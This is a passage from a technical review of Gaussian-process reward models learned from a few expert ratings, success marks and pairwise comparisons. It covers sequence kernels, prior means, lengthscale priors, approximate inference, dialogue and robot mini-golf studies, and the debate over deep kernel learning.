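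A comparison doesn't reveal either episode's total reward, so the Gaussian-process version labels the winner +½ and the loser −½ and treats these labels as totals. This is crude, because a good episode that loses to a better one gets the same label as a terrible episode that loses. Novoseller and colleagues say that modeling the comparisons directly is better justified in theory. Numerical ratings avoid the problem because a rating is already a noisy total.

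The experiments used three simulated worlds: a chain of six states called RiverSwim, random worlds with 10 states and five actions, and Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. A simulated user made mistakes at five different rates. Over 100 runs per setting, the algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and was competitive with an agent that received the true reward at every step. Performance didn't depend much on the reward model, though the Gaussian-process versions were often the best.

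These results are only weak support for a fixed set of 40 ratings, because the agent kept collecting episodes and could return to states whose reward was uncertain. Novoseller and colleagues also chose the hyperparameters by running each setting 30 times and comparing average performance, which requires a simulator that knows the true reward. In RiverSwim, they set the lengthscale of the Gaussian-process regression to zero for both states and actions, so the model treated the 12 state-action pairs as unrelated, and its good result there is no evidence that a kernel helps to generalize from one step to another.

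### Summing, averaging and the length of an episode

If step rewards have a variance of 1, the prior variance of the total reward over 100 steps is 100 when the step rewards are independent and 10,000 when they are perfectly correlated. Most episodes fall in between. If the features drift steadily, so that rewards ten steps apart have a correlation of 0.61, the variance of the total is about 2,300, or a standard deviation of 48.

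The amplitude for a step therefore has to be much smaller than for an episode. For a rating to have a prior standard deviation of 2 points, the step amplitude should be between 0.02 and 0.2, depending on how strongly the steps are correlated. The ratings do little to narrow that range, because a larger amplitude with weaker correlation can give the same spread of totals. The uncertainty of a single step reward can be wrong by a factor of up to ten even when the episode scores look fine.

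Averaging divides the double sum by $T_i T_j$, which leaves a prior variance between 0.01 and 1. When all episodes have 100 steps, averaging is the same as summing with a different amplitude. When lengths vary, the right choice depends on how the expert judges. In Mountain Car, every step gives a reward of −1 until the car reaches the top or 500 steps have passed. Every episode averages −1, so an averaging model couldn't distinguish a fast run from a failure, while a summing model easily could. But an expert who grades how neatly a robot folded a shirt may not care how long it took, and then averaging fits better. Storing every step of that episode twice would double the sum but leave the average and the expert's grade unchanged.

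Averaging complicates the step rewards because a policy learner adds them up. Each step's reward should therefore be $r(\phi)/T$, but $T$ isn't known until the episode ends. With recorded episodes we can fill in $T$ afterwards, but the reward of a step then depends on how many steps came later.

### Kernels on ordered sequences

The sum kernel ignores the order of steps. Suppose the features describe only the scene. In one episode the block lies on the floor for 50 steps and then in the box for 50, and in another it starts in the box and ends on the floor. Both episodes contain the same steps, so the sum kernel gives them a correlation of 1 and the model gives them the same score, although an expert would call the first a success and the second a failure. When only the ending matters, a simple fix is to add the time, or a marker for the final step, to the features.

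Signature kernels account for the order of events when comparing episodes. *Bayesian Learning from Sequential Data using Gaussian Processes with Signature Covariances* (Toth and Oberhauser, 2019) treats a sequence as a path through feature space and describes it by its signature, a series of iterated integrals. The first level records the total change in each feature. The second records how much one feature changed before another did, for every pair of features, and higher levels do the same for longer chains.

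For example, suppose two features are the gripper's position and the block's height. In one episode the gripper moves by 1 and then the block rises by 1, and in the other the block rises first. The total changes are the same, so the first level can't separate the episodes. At the second level, the entry for "gripper before block" is 1 in the first episode and 0 in the second, and the entry for "block before gripper" is the reverse. The kernel is a weighted sum of inner products, one per level. The second-level inner product is 1.5 for either episode with itself and 0.5 between the two.

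Signatures make sequences of different lengths comparable, and a linear function of the signature can approximate any continuous function of the path as closely as desired. However, two paths that differ only in speed have the same signature. To let speed matter, Toth and Oberhauser add time as an extra feature, multiplied by a parameter $\tau$. Speed has no effect at $\tau = 0$ and more effect at larger values. Since $\tau$ reflects how much the expert minds a slow robot, it is one more hyperparameter to estimate from the ratings.

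With 512 features, the second level of the signature has 262,144 entries and the fourth, the highest that Toth and Oberhauser used, has 69 billion. The kernel formula avoids computing these entries explicitly, but the time needed to compare two sequences still grows with the product of their lengths. Toth and Oberhauser reduced this to linear growth by comparing each sequence with a set of learned reference points. *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures* (2025) cites a later approximation, random Fourier signature features.

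Toth and Oberhauser's experiments suggest that the plain signature kernel suits small datasets. They compared six Gaussian-process classifiers on 16 sets of labeled time series. On the sets with fewer than 300 training sequences, the plain signature kernel had the best average rank, 2.2 on a measure that penalizes poor calibration and 2.8 on accuracy. Two models that put an ordinary kernel on top of a recurrent neural network ranked between 4.0 and 4.7. On larger sets, a recurrent network combined with the signature kernel did best. They attribute the difference to the small number of parameters in the plain version. But 300 is far more than 40, and the labels were classes of time series, not an expert's opinion of behaviour.

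A signature model scores the whole episode, as a model on summary features does. One could still get step rewards by scoring the episode so far after each step and taking the differences between consecutive scores, which add up to the final score. But the model would then have to score unfinished episodes, and the expert has rated only complete ones.

Another kernel compares the policies that produced the episodes. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to use trajectory data when searching for good policy parameters $\theta$. Two parameter vectors can be far apart and still produce the same behaviour, so their behaviour-based kernel measures the distance between the distributions of trajectories that the policies induce:

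$$k(\theta, \theta') = e^{-\alpha D}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta \,\|\, P_{\theta'})} + \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(P_{\theta'} \,\|\, P_\theta)}.$$

*A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) writes the probability of a trajectory as the product of the initial-state probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Two policies in the same environment differ only in their action probabilities, so the other terms cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities. The divergence can then be estimated from recorded actions without a model of the environment.

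The divergence grows with episode length, much as the variance of a total does. Suppose at every step one policy picks the left action with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.8. Over 100 steps the two divergences are 3.7 and 4.4, so $D$ is about 4.0, and with $\alpha = 1$ the kernel value is 0.02. So two fairly similar policies count as almost unrelated unless $\alpha$ is much smaller. If both policies are deterministic and ever choose different actions in a state they visit, the divergence is infinite.

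According to Rai and colleagues, the behaviour-based kernel improved on a standard squared-exponential kernel, but it needs trajectories for every policy it compares. For a walking robot, this means running a simulation or a real trial each time, which Antonova and colleagues considered as much work as evaluating the policy outright. *Deep Kernels for Optimizing Locomotion Controllers* (2017) avoids the repeated simulations with a neural network that predicts a summary of the trajectory from the controller's parameters. The need for trajectories matters less with a pool of recorded episodes, where they already exist. The larger problem is that the behaviour-based kernel gives every episode of a policy the same score, including the failures. It therefore suits an expert who rates versions of an agent, but it can't pick out the good episodes in a log.

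### The prior mean

Far from the ratings, predictions return to the prior, so the prior mean determines the score of an unfamiliar episode. The table gives the posterior mean for the earlier two-rating example under three prior means, with the same hyperparameters. The constant of −2 is pessimistic, and the hand-written rule $x - 1$ happens to match both ratings.

| Episode | Expert's rating | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean −2 | Prior mean $x - 1$ | Standard deviation |
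|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | −1 | −0.90 | −1.06 | −1.00 | 0.30 |
| $x = 1$ | none | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| $x = 2$ | +1 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| $x = 5$ | none | 0.01 | −1.97 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The three models' posterior means differ by at most 0.3 on the rated episodes and by 6 on the unfamiliar one. Their standard deviations are the same because the prior mean doesn't appear in the variance formula. A learner that maximizes the posterior mean would avoid $x = 5$ under the pessimistic prior, treat it as average under the zero prior and prefer it to everything else under the hand-written rule. With 40 labels and 20,000 pool episodes, much of the pool may be as unfamiliar as $x = 5$.

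Antonova and colleagues note that the prior mean can be zero when no relevant knowledge of the task is available. Zero is a neutral choice when the aim is to search, because the next trial will correct a wrong guess. Offline learning has no next trial, so a policy that drifts into unrated behaviour keeps collecting average rewards there. A pessimistic constant prevents this but also marks down good episodes that merely look unusual. If most of the pool is unfamiliar, nearly all of it gets the same low score, and the learner has little basis for choosing among episodes.

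Another form of pessimism is to subtract two standard deviations from the zero-mean prediction. This also gives about −2 at $x = 5$, but it gives −1.27 at $x = 1$, compared with −0.04 under the pessimistic prior, because the standard deviation there, between the two ratings, is still 0.64. The constant prior mean mainly affects episodes far from every rating, while the subtraction also affects those between ratings.

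With a sum kernel, the constant prior mean applies to each step. A step mean of −0.02 lowers the predicted score of an unfamiliar 100-step episode by 2 points and that of a 200-step episode by 4. If episodes can end early, a negative step mean favours short episodes regardless of what they achieved, and a positive one favours long episodes. Subtracting the average rating from each label has a similar effect because it spreads that average over 100 steps in one episode and 200 in another. This is harmless only if all episodes are equally long.

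If a hand-written reward is the prior mean, the Gaussian process learns a correction to it. The posterior mean follows the ratings near the rated episodes and returns to the hand-written reward elsewhere. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues list prior knowledge of the expected return among the main ways for a robot to learn within a handful of trials. The risk is that the hand-written reward still determines most scores in the pool. If it rewards the gripper for being above the box, the model will correct this only in the few kinds of episodes where the expert's ratings have shown it to be wrong. Plotting the posterior mean against the hand-written reward over the whole pool shows how many scores the ratings have changed.

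Rai and colleagues use a related correction. Their walking score comes from a simulator, so they model the gap between a controller's score in simulation and on the robot with a second Gaussian process whose prior mean is zero. The predicted gap is an extra input to the kernel. A controller that walked in simulation but fell in reality therefore lowers the predictions only for controllers with a similar simulated score and a similar gap. Their results were preliminary and came from simulation.

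### Lengthscales from 40 labels

Distances grow with the number of features, so a lengthscale that works in one dimension can be useless in 512. If the features are independent and each has a variance of 1, two random steps are about 32 units apart. At a lengthscale of 1, their correlation is $e^{-512}$, which is effectively zero, so the ratings provide no information about most of the pool. A lengthscale of 22.6, the square root of 512, gives a correlation of 0.37. The starting value also matters because a covariance that is numerically zero has a gradient of zero, so an optimizer that starts at 1 may stay there.

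A prior on the lengthscale prevents the extreme fits that two ratings produced earlier. Let $\ln \ell$ have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which gives most of the probability to lengthscales between 0.4 and 2.7. The fit then maximizes

$$\log p(y \mid \ell) - \tfrac{1}{2} (\ln \ell)^2.$$

With the same amplitude and noise variance as before, the best lengthscale is now about 2 for equal ratings and 0.8 for opposite ones, so the ratings still influence the result and neither value is absurd. For the 512 features of the running example, the prior should be centred near 22.6 instead of 1. The amplitude also needs a prior, centred so that the standard deviation of an episode's total matches the spread of the ratings.

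Giving each feature its own lengthscale, known as automatic relevance determination, lets the fit ignore a feature by making its lengthscale very long. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (2022) uses this kind of kernel for simulated control problems, such as a pendulum and a cartpole, and sets the lengthscales by maximum likelihood. Those problems have few inputs, and the method collects new data as it runs.

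With 512 features and 40 ratings, the fit would mostly reflect chance correlations. If the features were independent of each other and unrelated to the ratings, the one that matched the ratings best would typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with them. Maximum likelihood would tend to give that feature a short lengthscale and the others long ones, and the model would then score 20,000 episodes largely by an irrelevant feature.

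A compromise is to use one lengthscale per group of features, such as one for the gripper, one for the block and one for time. Rai and colleagues propose something similar for their walking score, with a separate weight for each of its four components, but leave testing it to future work. Four or five lengthscales with priors are about as many as can plausibly be estimated from 40 ratings. A finer division needs information from outside the ratings, such as a network trained on the unlabeled pool.

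## Fitting success labels and pairwise comparisons

With numerical ratings, the posterior could be computed exactly because the prior and the rating errors were both Gaussian, and multiplying two Gaussian densities gives another Gaussian. The likelihood of a success label is instead a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as the reward increases. Multiplying the prior by that curve gives a skewed density with no simple formula for its mean or variance. Pairwise comparisons cause the same problem.

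### Likelihoods for marks and choices

Suppose the expert marks an episode as a success whenever its reward $f$ plus a random error is above zero. Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma_n$ lead to the probit likelihood, and errors with a logistic distribution lead to the logistic likelihood:

$$p(\text{success} \mid f) = \Phi(f/\sigma_n), \qquad p(\text{success} \mid f) = s(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}.$$

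$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The logistic and probit curves are almost the same near zero but differ in the tails. If the expert labels an episode a failure when the model scores it highly, the log-likelihood falls in proportion to $f$ under the logistic and to $f^2$ under the probit, so a single careless label distorts a probit model more. The probit is easier to average over the posterior. With $\sigma_n = 1$, a posterior with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$ gives a success probability of $\Phi(\mu/\sqrt{1+v})$.

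For comparisons, suppose that the expert's view of each episode has its own Gaussian error and that the expert picks whichever looks better. The difference between the two errors has variance $2\sigma_n^2$, so

$$p(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{R_A - R_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right).$$

Qiao and Beling derive this form for choices between actions, building on earlier work by Chu and Ghahramani. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve instead:

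$$p(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = s(R_A - R_B).$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an episode whose reward is 1 higher than another's is preferred 73% of the time, and one whose reward is 2 higher is preferred 88% of the time. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2024) presents five Gaussian-process models for preferences between objects and shows which situations suit each.

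### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation replaces the skewed posterior with a Gaussian placed at its peak. Let $f$ be the vector of rewards of the labeled episodes, $K$ their prior covariance and $L(f) = \log p(y \mid f)$ the log-likelihood of the labels. With a zero prior mean, and up to a constant,

$$\log p(f \mid y) = L(f) - \tfrac{1}{2} f^\top K^{-1} f.$$

At the peak $\hat f$ the gradient is zero, so $\hat f = K \nabla L(\hat f)$. The unknown appears on both sides, so software solves the equation by Newton's method. The matrix of second derivatives at the peak is $-(K^{-1} + W)$, where $W = -\nabla\nabla L(\hat f)$. The Gaussian with that peak and curvature is

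$$p(f \mid y) \approx \mathcal{N}\big(\hat f,\ (K^{-1}+W)^{-1}\big).$$

A new episode whose covariances with the labeled ones are $k_*$ then has mean and variance

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top K^{-1}\hat f, \qquad v_* = k_{**} - k_*^\top (I + WK)^{-1} W k_*,$$

where $k_{**}$ is its prior variance. To get step rewards, take $K$ from the sum kernel and replace $k_*$ with the covariances between a step and the labeled episodes. If the labels are ratings with Gaussian noise, $W$ is $I/\sigma_n^2$ and the formulas reduce to the exact ones.

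Take one episode with a standard normal prior and one success mark under the logistic likelihood. The log posterior is $-f^2/2 + \log s(f)$, which peaks where

$$f = 1 - s(f) = \frac{1}{1+e^{f}}.$$

The solution is $\hat f \approx 0.40$. The curvature of the likelihood there is $W = s(1-s) = 0.60 \times 0.40 = 0.24$, so the variance is $1/(1+0.24) \approx 0.81$. Numerical integration gives a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, so the approximation is good here.

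The mark reduces the variance as much as a numerical rating with noise variance $1/0.24$, or about 4.2. Since $s(1-s)$ never exceeds 0.25, a logistic success mark is never more informative than a rating with noise variance 4.

With success labels, unlike with ratings, the variance depends slightly on the labels themselves. If two episodes with identical features are both labeled successes, the variance of their reward falls to 0.69. If one is labeled a success and the other a failure, it falls to 0.67, so contradictory labels don't increase the model's uncertainty.

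### When to use something better

The Laplace approximation gets worse as the prior amplitude grows. With an amplitude of 10 instead of 1, one success label gives a Laplace posterior with mean 3.4 and variance 24, while the exact posterior has mean 7.9 and variance 38. The probability that the reward is negative is 5% under the exact posterior and 24% under the Laplace approximation. The fitted amplitude can get this high when one feature cleanly separates a few labels.

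Expectation propagation also returns a Gaussian, but it replaces each label's likelihood with a Gaussian factor and adjusts the factors in turn until swapping any one of them for the exact likelihood leaves the overall means and variances unchanged. For a single label it recovers the exact mean and variance. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) use Laplace because it is faster, though they describe expectation propagation as more accurate. With 40 fixed labels, the matrices are tiny and the fit runs only once, so speed is no reason to prefer Laplace.

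Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling is the better choice when no Gaussian approximates the posterior well. In the example with amplitude 10, even a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives a negative reward a 10% probability, twice the true value. Sampling is also safer if the likelihood allows for careless marks, for example by keeping the probability of either mark at 10% or more. The posterior can then have several peaks, and Newton's method finds only one. A sampler can also draw the hyperparameters along with the rewards, which matters with so few labels.

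### What comparisons leave open

Adding a constant to every reward leaves every difference $R_A - R_B$ unchanged, so no number of comparisons can detect it. In the Laplace formulas, each comparison under Bradley–Terry contributes

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

to the rows and columns of $W$ for its two episodes, where $p$ is the fitted probability of the choice. Multiplying this by a vector of equal numbers gives zero, so the labels provide no information in that direction, and only the prior limits the constant.

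Suppose the rewards of two unrelated episodes, A and B, each have a prior variance of 1, and the expert prefers A to B. The comparison reduces the variance of the difference from 2 to 1.38, and the variance of each reward from 1 to 0.85. Software that adds the two reward variances would report 1.69 for the difference instead of 1.38. Even if the expert repeated the comparison until the difference was known exactly, each reward would still have a variance of 0.5, or 0.95 if the prior correlation between the rewards were 0.9.

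In a pool of similar episodes, every score can have nearly its full prior variance even when the ranking is almost certain. A pessimistic rule that subtracts two standard deviations from each score would then penalize episodes for uncertainty that can't affect any choice between them. The relevant variance for choosing between two episodes is that of the difference in their scores, which depends on their covariance. It can also be estimated by sampling whole reward functions from the posterior, because the constant shared by all the scores cancels within each sample.

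Bıyık and colleagues remove the constant by fixing the reward at zero for one arbitrary feature vector $\bar\Psi$. Their kernel is the squared-exponential kernel minus a correction:

$$k(a,b) = e^{-\theta\|a-b\|^2} - e^{-\theta\|a-\bar\Psi\|^2 - \theta\|b-\bar\Psi\|^2}.$$

This is the covariance left after conditioning on a reward of exactly zero at $\bar\Psi$. They argue that this adds no assumption, since any reward function can be shifted to pass through zero there without changing a preference. That holds for each function but not quite for the prior, because under this kernel the difference in reward between $\bar\Psi$ and a distant episode has a prior variance of 1, while the difference between two episodes far from $\bar\Psi$ and from each other has a variance of 2. With few comparisons, the choice of $\bar\Psi$ can therefore affect the predictions.

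A few success labels alongside the comparisons would determine the reward's additive constant, because a reward of zero means an even chance of success. The constant also matters when the model assigns a reward to each step. If all the compared episodes last 100 steps, comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward, but that constant would change the behavior of a policy that can end its episodes early.

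### Success marks from callers

An early system that learned from success labels handled telephone enquiries about restaurants, using a database of about 150 venues in Cambridge. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained its policy and reward model at the same time on calls from paid crowd workers. Each dialogue earned 20 points if it succeeded and lost one point per turn.

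Dialogues vary in length, so a recurrent network first turned each one into a vector of 64 numbers. It read 74 features per turn in both directions, and its hidden states were averaged to give the vector. A second network learned to reconstruct the turns from the vector, so training needed no success labels, only 8,565 recorded dialogues. The 20,000 unlabeled episodes of the running example could be used the same way.

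The reward model was a Gaussian-process classifier on these vectors, with a probit likelihood and a squared-exponential kernel plus a noise term for careless answers. Expectation propagation approximated the posterior. At the end of each dialogue, the model computed the probability of success. If it lay between $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" The answer updated the model and supplied the policy's reward. If the probability fell outside that range, the policy learned from the model's prediction. The threshold $\lambda$ began at 1, so that nearly every caller got the question, and fell to 0.85 over the first 50 dialogues.

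This rule treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. A probability of 0.5 can mean that the dialogue is unfamiliar or that callers disagree about dialogues like it. Another answer helps much less in the second case. The noise test of Daniel and colleagues is meant to distinguish the two cases.

Su and colleagues trained three policies with each of four sources of reward and measured how often callers reported success:

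| Source of the reward | Dialogues 400–500 | Dialogues 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's mark, only where it matched the assigned task | 85.0% | not run |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated dialogues | 89.0% | not run |
| Caller's mark, every time | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process, asking when uncertain | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The standard errors were about 2 points in the first column and 1 in the second. The last three systems did not differ significantly up to dialogue 500, but the Gaussian process's later lead over raw marks was significant. Su and colleagues attribute this lead to the noise model, since callers often forgot part of their task or answered carelessly. Over 850 dialogues, the Gaussian process needed about 150 answers per policy, while the raw-mark system needed one for every dialogue.

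The reward model was much better at recognizing success than failure. Over the three policies, it scored 2,096 dialogues without asking the caller, and callers considered 204 of them failures. It recognized only 52% of those failures, so about 98 failed dialogues earned the success bonus. Its accuracy was 95%, but always predicting success would have been 90% accurate. Su and colleagues attribute the weakness to the imbalance in the labels, which grew as the policy improved. The log in the running example could be just as imbalanced if it comes from a competent agent.

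### Mini-golf by comparison

Bıyık and colleagues replaced marks with comparisons. They describe each trajectory by a few features, put a Gaussian process on the reward as a function of those features, and fit it to the answers with the probit likelihood. To choose the next question, they pick the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the reward:

$$h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{2\sigma_n^2 + g}}\right)\right) - \mathbb{E}_f\left[h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_n}\right)\right)\right].$$

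Here $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer in bits, and $g$ is the posterior variance of the difference. The first term is large when the model can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would find the question hard even if the reward were known, so subtracting it favours easy questions.

With a noise variance of 1, comparing two unrelated trajectories whose rewards each have mean 0 and variance 1 gives 0.28 bits of information. Comparing two nearly identical trajectories, whose reward difference has variance $g = 0.01$, gives only about 0.002 bits, although the model gives either answer a 50% chance in both cases. Bıyık and colleagues' published closed-form approximation gives 0.41 bits for the first pair. It seems to leave out a factor of 2 in the noise variance, so anyone who reuses it should check.

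The simulations covered two tasks, each repeated five times with up to 200 questions. In one, a car responds to another car that cuts in front of it. In the other, a robot hits a falling capsule into a basket. A program answered the questions using a hidden reward function that was either linear or quadratic in the features. When the function was quadratic, the Gaussian process predicted answers better than a linear reward model, whose results varied widely between runs. When it was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up.

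Choosing which pairs to ask about also worked better than picking them at random, though this depended on the test set. Random action sequences mostly produce dull behaviour, such as a car that edges back and forth, so the researchers tested on a sample spread evenly over the features. They warn that if dull trajectories dominate the test set, random questions can appear to work as well as chosen ones, or better.

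In the user study, ten people taught a real robot arm a variant of mini-golf. Each person assigned scores from 2 to 9 to eight targets. The robot had no access to these scores and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Everyone answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random questions for testing, in shuffled order. Each method's best shot was then graded from 1 to 9.

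| Method | Accuracy on test questions | Grade of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

Both advantages of the first method were significant at the 5% level. The accuracies were measured on only 50 test answers in total, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.62 is six answers. The task also suited the Gaussian process, because a reward that is linear in speed and angle always peaks at the edge of the robot's range, so it can never favour a target in the middle. A linear model with better features would have done better, and Bıyık and colleagues concede that their method still needs someone to design a small set of features.

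Later evidence on choosing which comparisons to ask for is mixed. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a master's dissertation written to explain conflicting earlier results, concludes that whether chosen comparisons work better than random ones depends strongly on the environment and the task.

### The information in each label

Daniel and colleagues contrast the single bit from a comparison with estimates of human channel capacity, which range from 1.6 to 3.9 bits, enough to tell apart 3 to 15 levels. Miller, in *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), defined channel capacity as the most information a person's judgments can convey about a stimulus, however much the stimuli vary. Daniel and colleagues add that the capacity can rise when stimuli have several dimensions, and that in one set of experiments people did somewhat better on a scale than with fixed categories, though the difference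 was not significant.

Channel capacity is only an upper limit. For a more direct comparison, the table uses the likelihoods above to calculate the average information one label gives about the reward, for unrelated episodes with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1.

| Label | Noise variance 0.1 | Noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1.73 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Success mark (probit) | 0.69 bits | 0.28 bits |
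| Comparison (probit) | 0.69 bits | 0.28 bits |

At equal noise, one rating is about as informative as two comparisons. Each comparison also requires the expert to watch two episodes, so 40 comparisons with no shared episodes would take 80 viewings.

The assumption that ratings and comparisons are equally noisy is doubtful. Daniel and colleagues accept that people judge better relatively than absolutely, and Bıyık and colleagues argue that people struggle to assign reward values at all. If comparisons have a noise variance of 0.1 and ratings have 1, a comparison gives more information than a rating, 0.69 bits against 0.50. With comparison noise still at 0.1, the two are equally informative when the rating noise variance is about 0.6. An expert can find out which kind of label is more informative in their case by rating a few episodes twice, some hours apart, and repeating a few comparisons.

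Success labels are also less informative when most episodes end the same way. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, a label provides at most 0.47 bits of information on average, even if the expert never makes a mistake. A comparison or rating can still distinguish a good success from a poor one.

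## Learning the kernel with a neural network

One lengthscale per group of features works only if the features are already good. Raw camera images are poor inputs for an ordinary kernel. Nudging the camera changes most of the pixels but not the robot's behaviour, so a squared-exponential kernel on pixels would treat recordings from before and after the nudge as unrelated. Deep kernel learning passes the inputs through a neural network before applying the kernel, and trains the network on the labels so that distances between its outputs reflect differences in reward.

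### How a deep kernel works

Training repeats four steps:

1. A network $g_\phi$ with weights $\phi$ turns each input $x$ into a short vector $v = g_\phi(x)$.
2. An ordinary kernel, usually the squared exponential, compares the vectors: $k_{\text{deep}}(x, x') = k(g_\phi(x), g_\phi(x'))$.
3. The software computes the log marginal likelihood of the labels from the resulting covariance matrix.
4. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights together with the lengthscales, amplitude and noise variance to raise the marginal likelihood.

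Predictions then come from the usual formulas for the posterior mean and variance. The network can process a whole episode at once, or one step at a time inside the sum kernel. The formulas for step rewards don't change.

A network can learn which differences between images matter, and the Gaussian process gives an uncertainty estimate after a single pass through the network. The 2016 paper that named the method claimed that the marginal likelihood sets the model's complexity automatically, without regularization or cross-validation. But every network weight is a hyperparameter. A small network with 512 input features, hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, and two outputs has 56,452 weights, about 1,400 for each of the 40 labels.

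### Worse than an ordinary network

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, tested the claim with a network of the size just described on a toy problem with one input and 200 data points. An ordinary Gaussian process gave a smooth curve, while the deep kernel's curve was jagged and extrapolated badly. The same network without a Gaussian process, trained on squared error for the same number of steps, overfitted less than the deep kernel.

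They then plotted the correlations that each kernel assigned. Under the ordinary kernel, the correlation with a given point fell with distance, as it should, but under the deep kernel it was close to 1 everywhere. Training was also unstable, and five runs from different starting weights ended with different marginal likelihoods and very different curves. The overfitting was substantially worse on a smaller subset of the 200 points.

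The same pattern appeared on five standard regression datasets, and the table shows the two small ones. The marginal likelihood is per data point, and the first and third rows give a lower bound on it. The held-out score is the average log-likelihood of labels the model was not trained on. Higher is better for both.

| Model | Boston, marginal likelihood | Boston, held-out | Energy, marginal likelihood | Energy, held-out |
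|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Gaussian process | −1.66 | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Deep kernel, all data in every step | 2.47 | −67.55 | 3.01 | −2.63 |
| Deep kernel, small random batches | 0.47 | −1.12 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Network alone, all data in every step | n/a | −132.41 | n/a | −0.04 |
| Network alone, small random batches | n/a | −5.61 | n/a | 0.62 |

The deep kernel with the highest marginal likelihood had by far the worst held-out score of the three Gaussian-process models. It also scored worse than the corresponding plain network on three of the five datasets, though not on Boston. Training on small random batches, which adds noise to each update, fixed most of this problem, and Ober and colleagues conclude that this noise explains the method's earlier successes. The fix is unlikely to help much with 40 labels, because a batch of 32 points, the size they used for Boston and Energy,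 would be most of the dataset.

### The dispute over the mechanism

Ober and colleagues also offered an explanation. Let the noise variance be $s\,\sigma_f^2$, and let $A = \hat K + sI$, where $\hat K$ is the matrix of correlations between the $N$ labeled inputs. The log marginal likelihood is then

$$\log p(y) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma_f^2}\, y^\top A^{-1} y - \frac{N}{2}\log \sigma_f^2 - \frac{1}{2}\log|A| - \frac{N}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

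Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma_f^2$ to zero gives the best signal variance:

$$\hat\sigma_f^2 = \frac{1}{N}\, y^\top A^{-1} y.$$

Substituting this into the first term, which measures fit, gives exactly $-N/2$. With 40 labels, the fit term is −20 at the optimum for every kernel with an adjustable amplitude. Any difference in log marginal likelihood between two trained kernels must therefore come from the complexity penalty, $\frac{N}{2}\log\sigma_f^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log|A|$. Ober and colleagues argued that $\sigma_f$ cannot shrink much without hurting the fit, so training mainly shrinks $|A|$ by correlating all the points.

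Four years later, Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, objected that this argument would apply to any kernel. A squared-exponential kernel can shrink $|A|$ simply by lengthening its lengthscale, yet ordinary Gaussian processes don't all end up as nearly straight lines. The reason is that $\hat\sigma_f^2$ is not a fixed number. It depends on the ratings and on all the other kernel parameters, written $\theta$. Substituting it everywhere gives

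$$\log p(y) = -\frac{N}{2}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\, y^\top A_\theta^{-1} y\right) - \frac{1}{2}\log|A_\theta| + \text{constant}.$$

The first term still measures how well the kernel suits the ratings, so a balance between fit and complexity remains.

Suppose two episodes are rated −1 and +1, and $s = 0.1$. Raising the correlation between them from 0.135 to 0.99 increases the best signal variance from 1.0 to 9.1, because nearly identical episodes can differ by 2 only if rewards vary a great deal. The log marginal likelihood falls by 1.35. If both ratings are +1, the same change in correlation raises it by 1.35. The fit term is −1 in all four cases, so the ratings affect the likelihood only through the best signal variance.

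The reply is right that, algebraically, a constant fit term doesn't imply that training will correlate everything. But Wilson and colleagues report no new experiments, and rearranging the formula doesn't change the jagged curves, the correlations near 1 or the held-out scores. They also accept that the marginal likelihood can overfit and that deep kernels need careful training, which is a weaker position than the one from 2016.

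The remaining fit term also does little to keep a flexible network from overfitting. Suppose the expert labels the 40 episodes by tossing a coin, giving 20 labels of +1 and 20 of −1, so there is nothing to learn. A single linear layer has 512 weights per output and only 40 equations to satisfy, so it can map every +1 episode to one point and every −1 episode to another point far away. The correlation is then 1 within each group and 0 between the groups. With an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the log marginal likelihood is +47, compared with −57 for a model that treats the labels as pure noise with variance 1. Shrinking the noise variance further increases the network's log marginal likelihood without limit.

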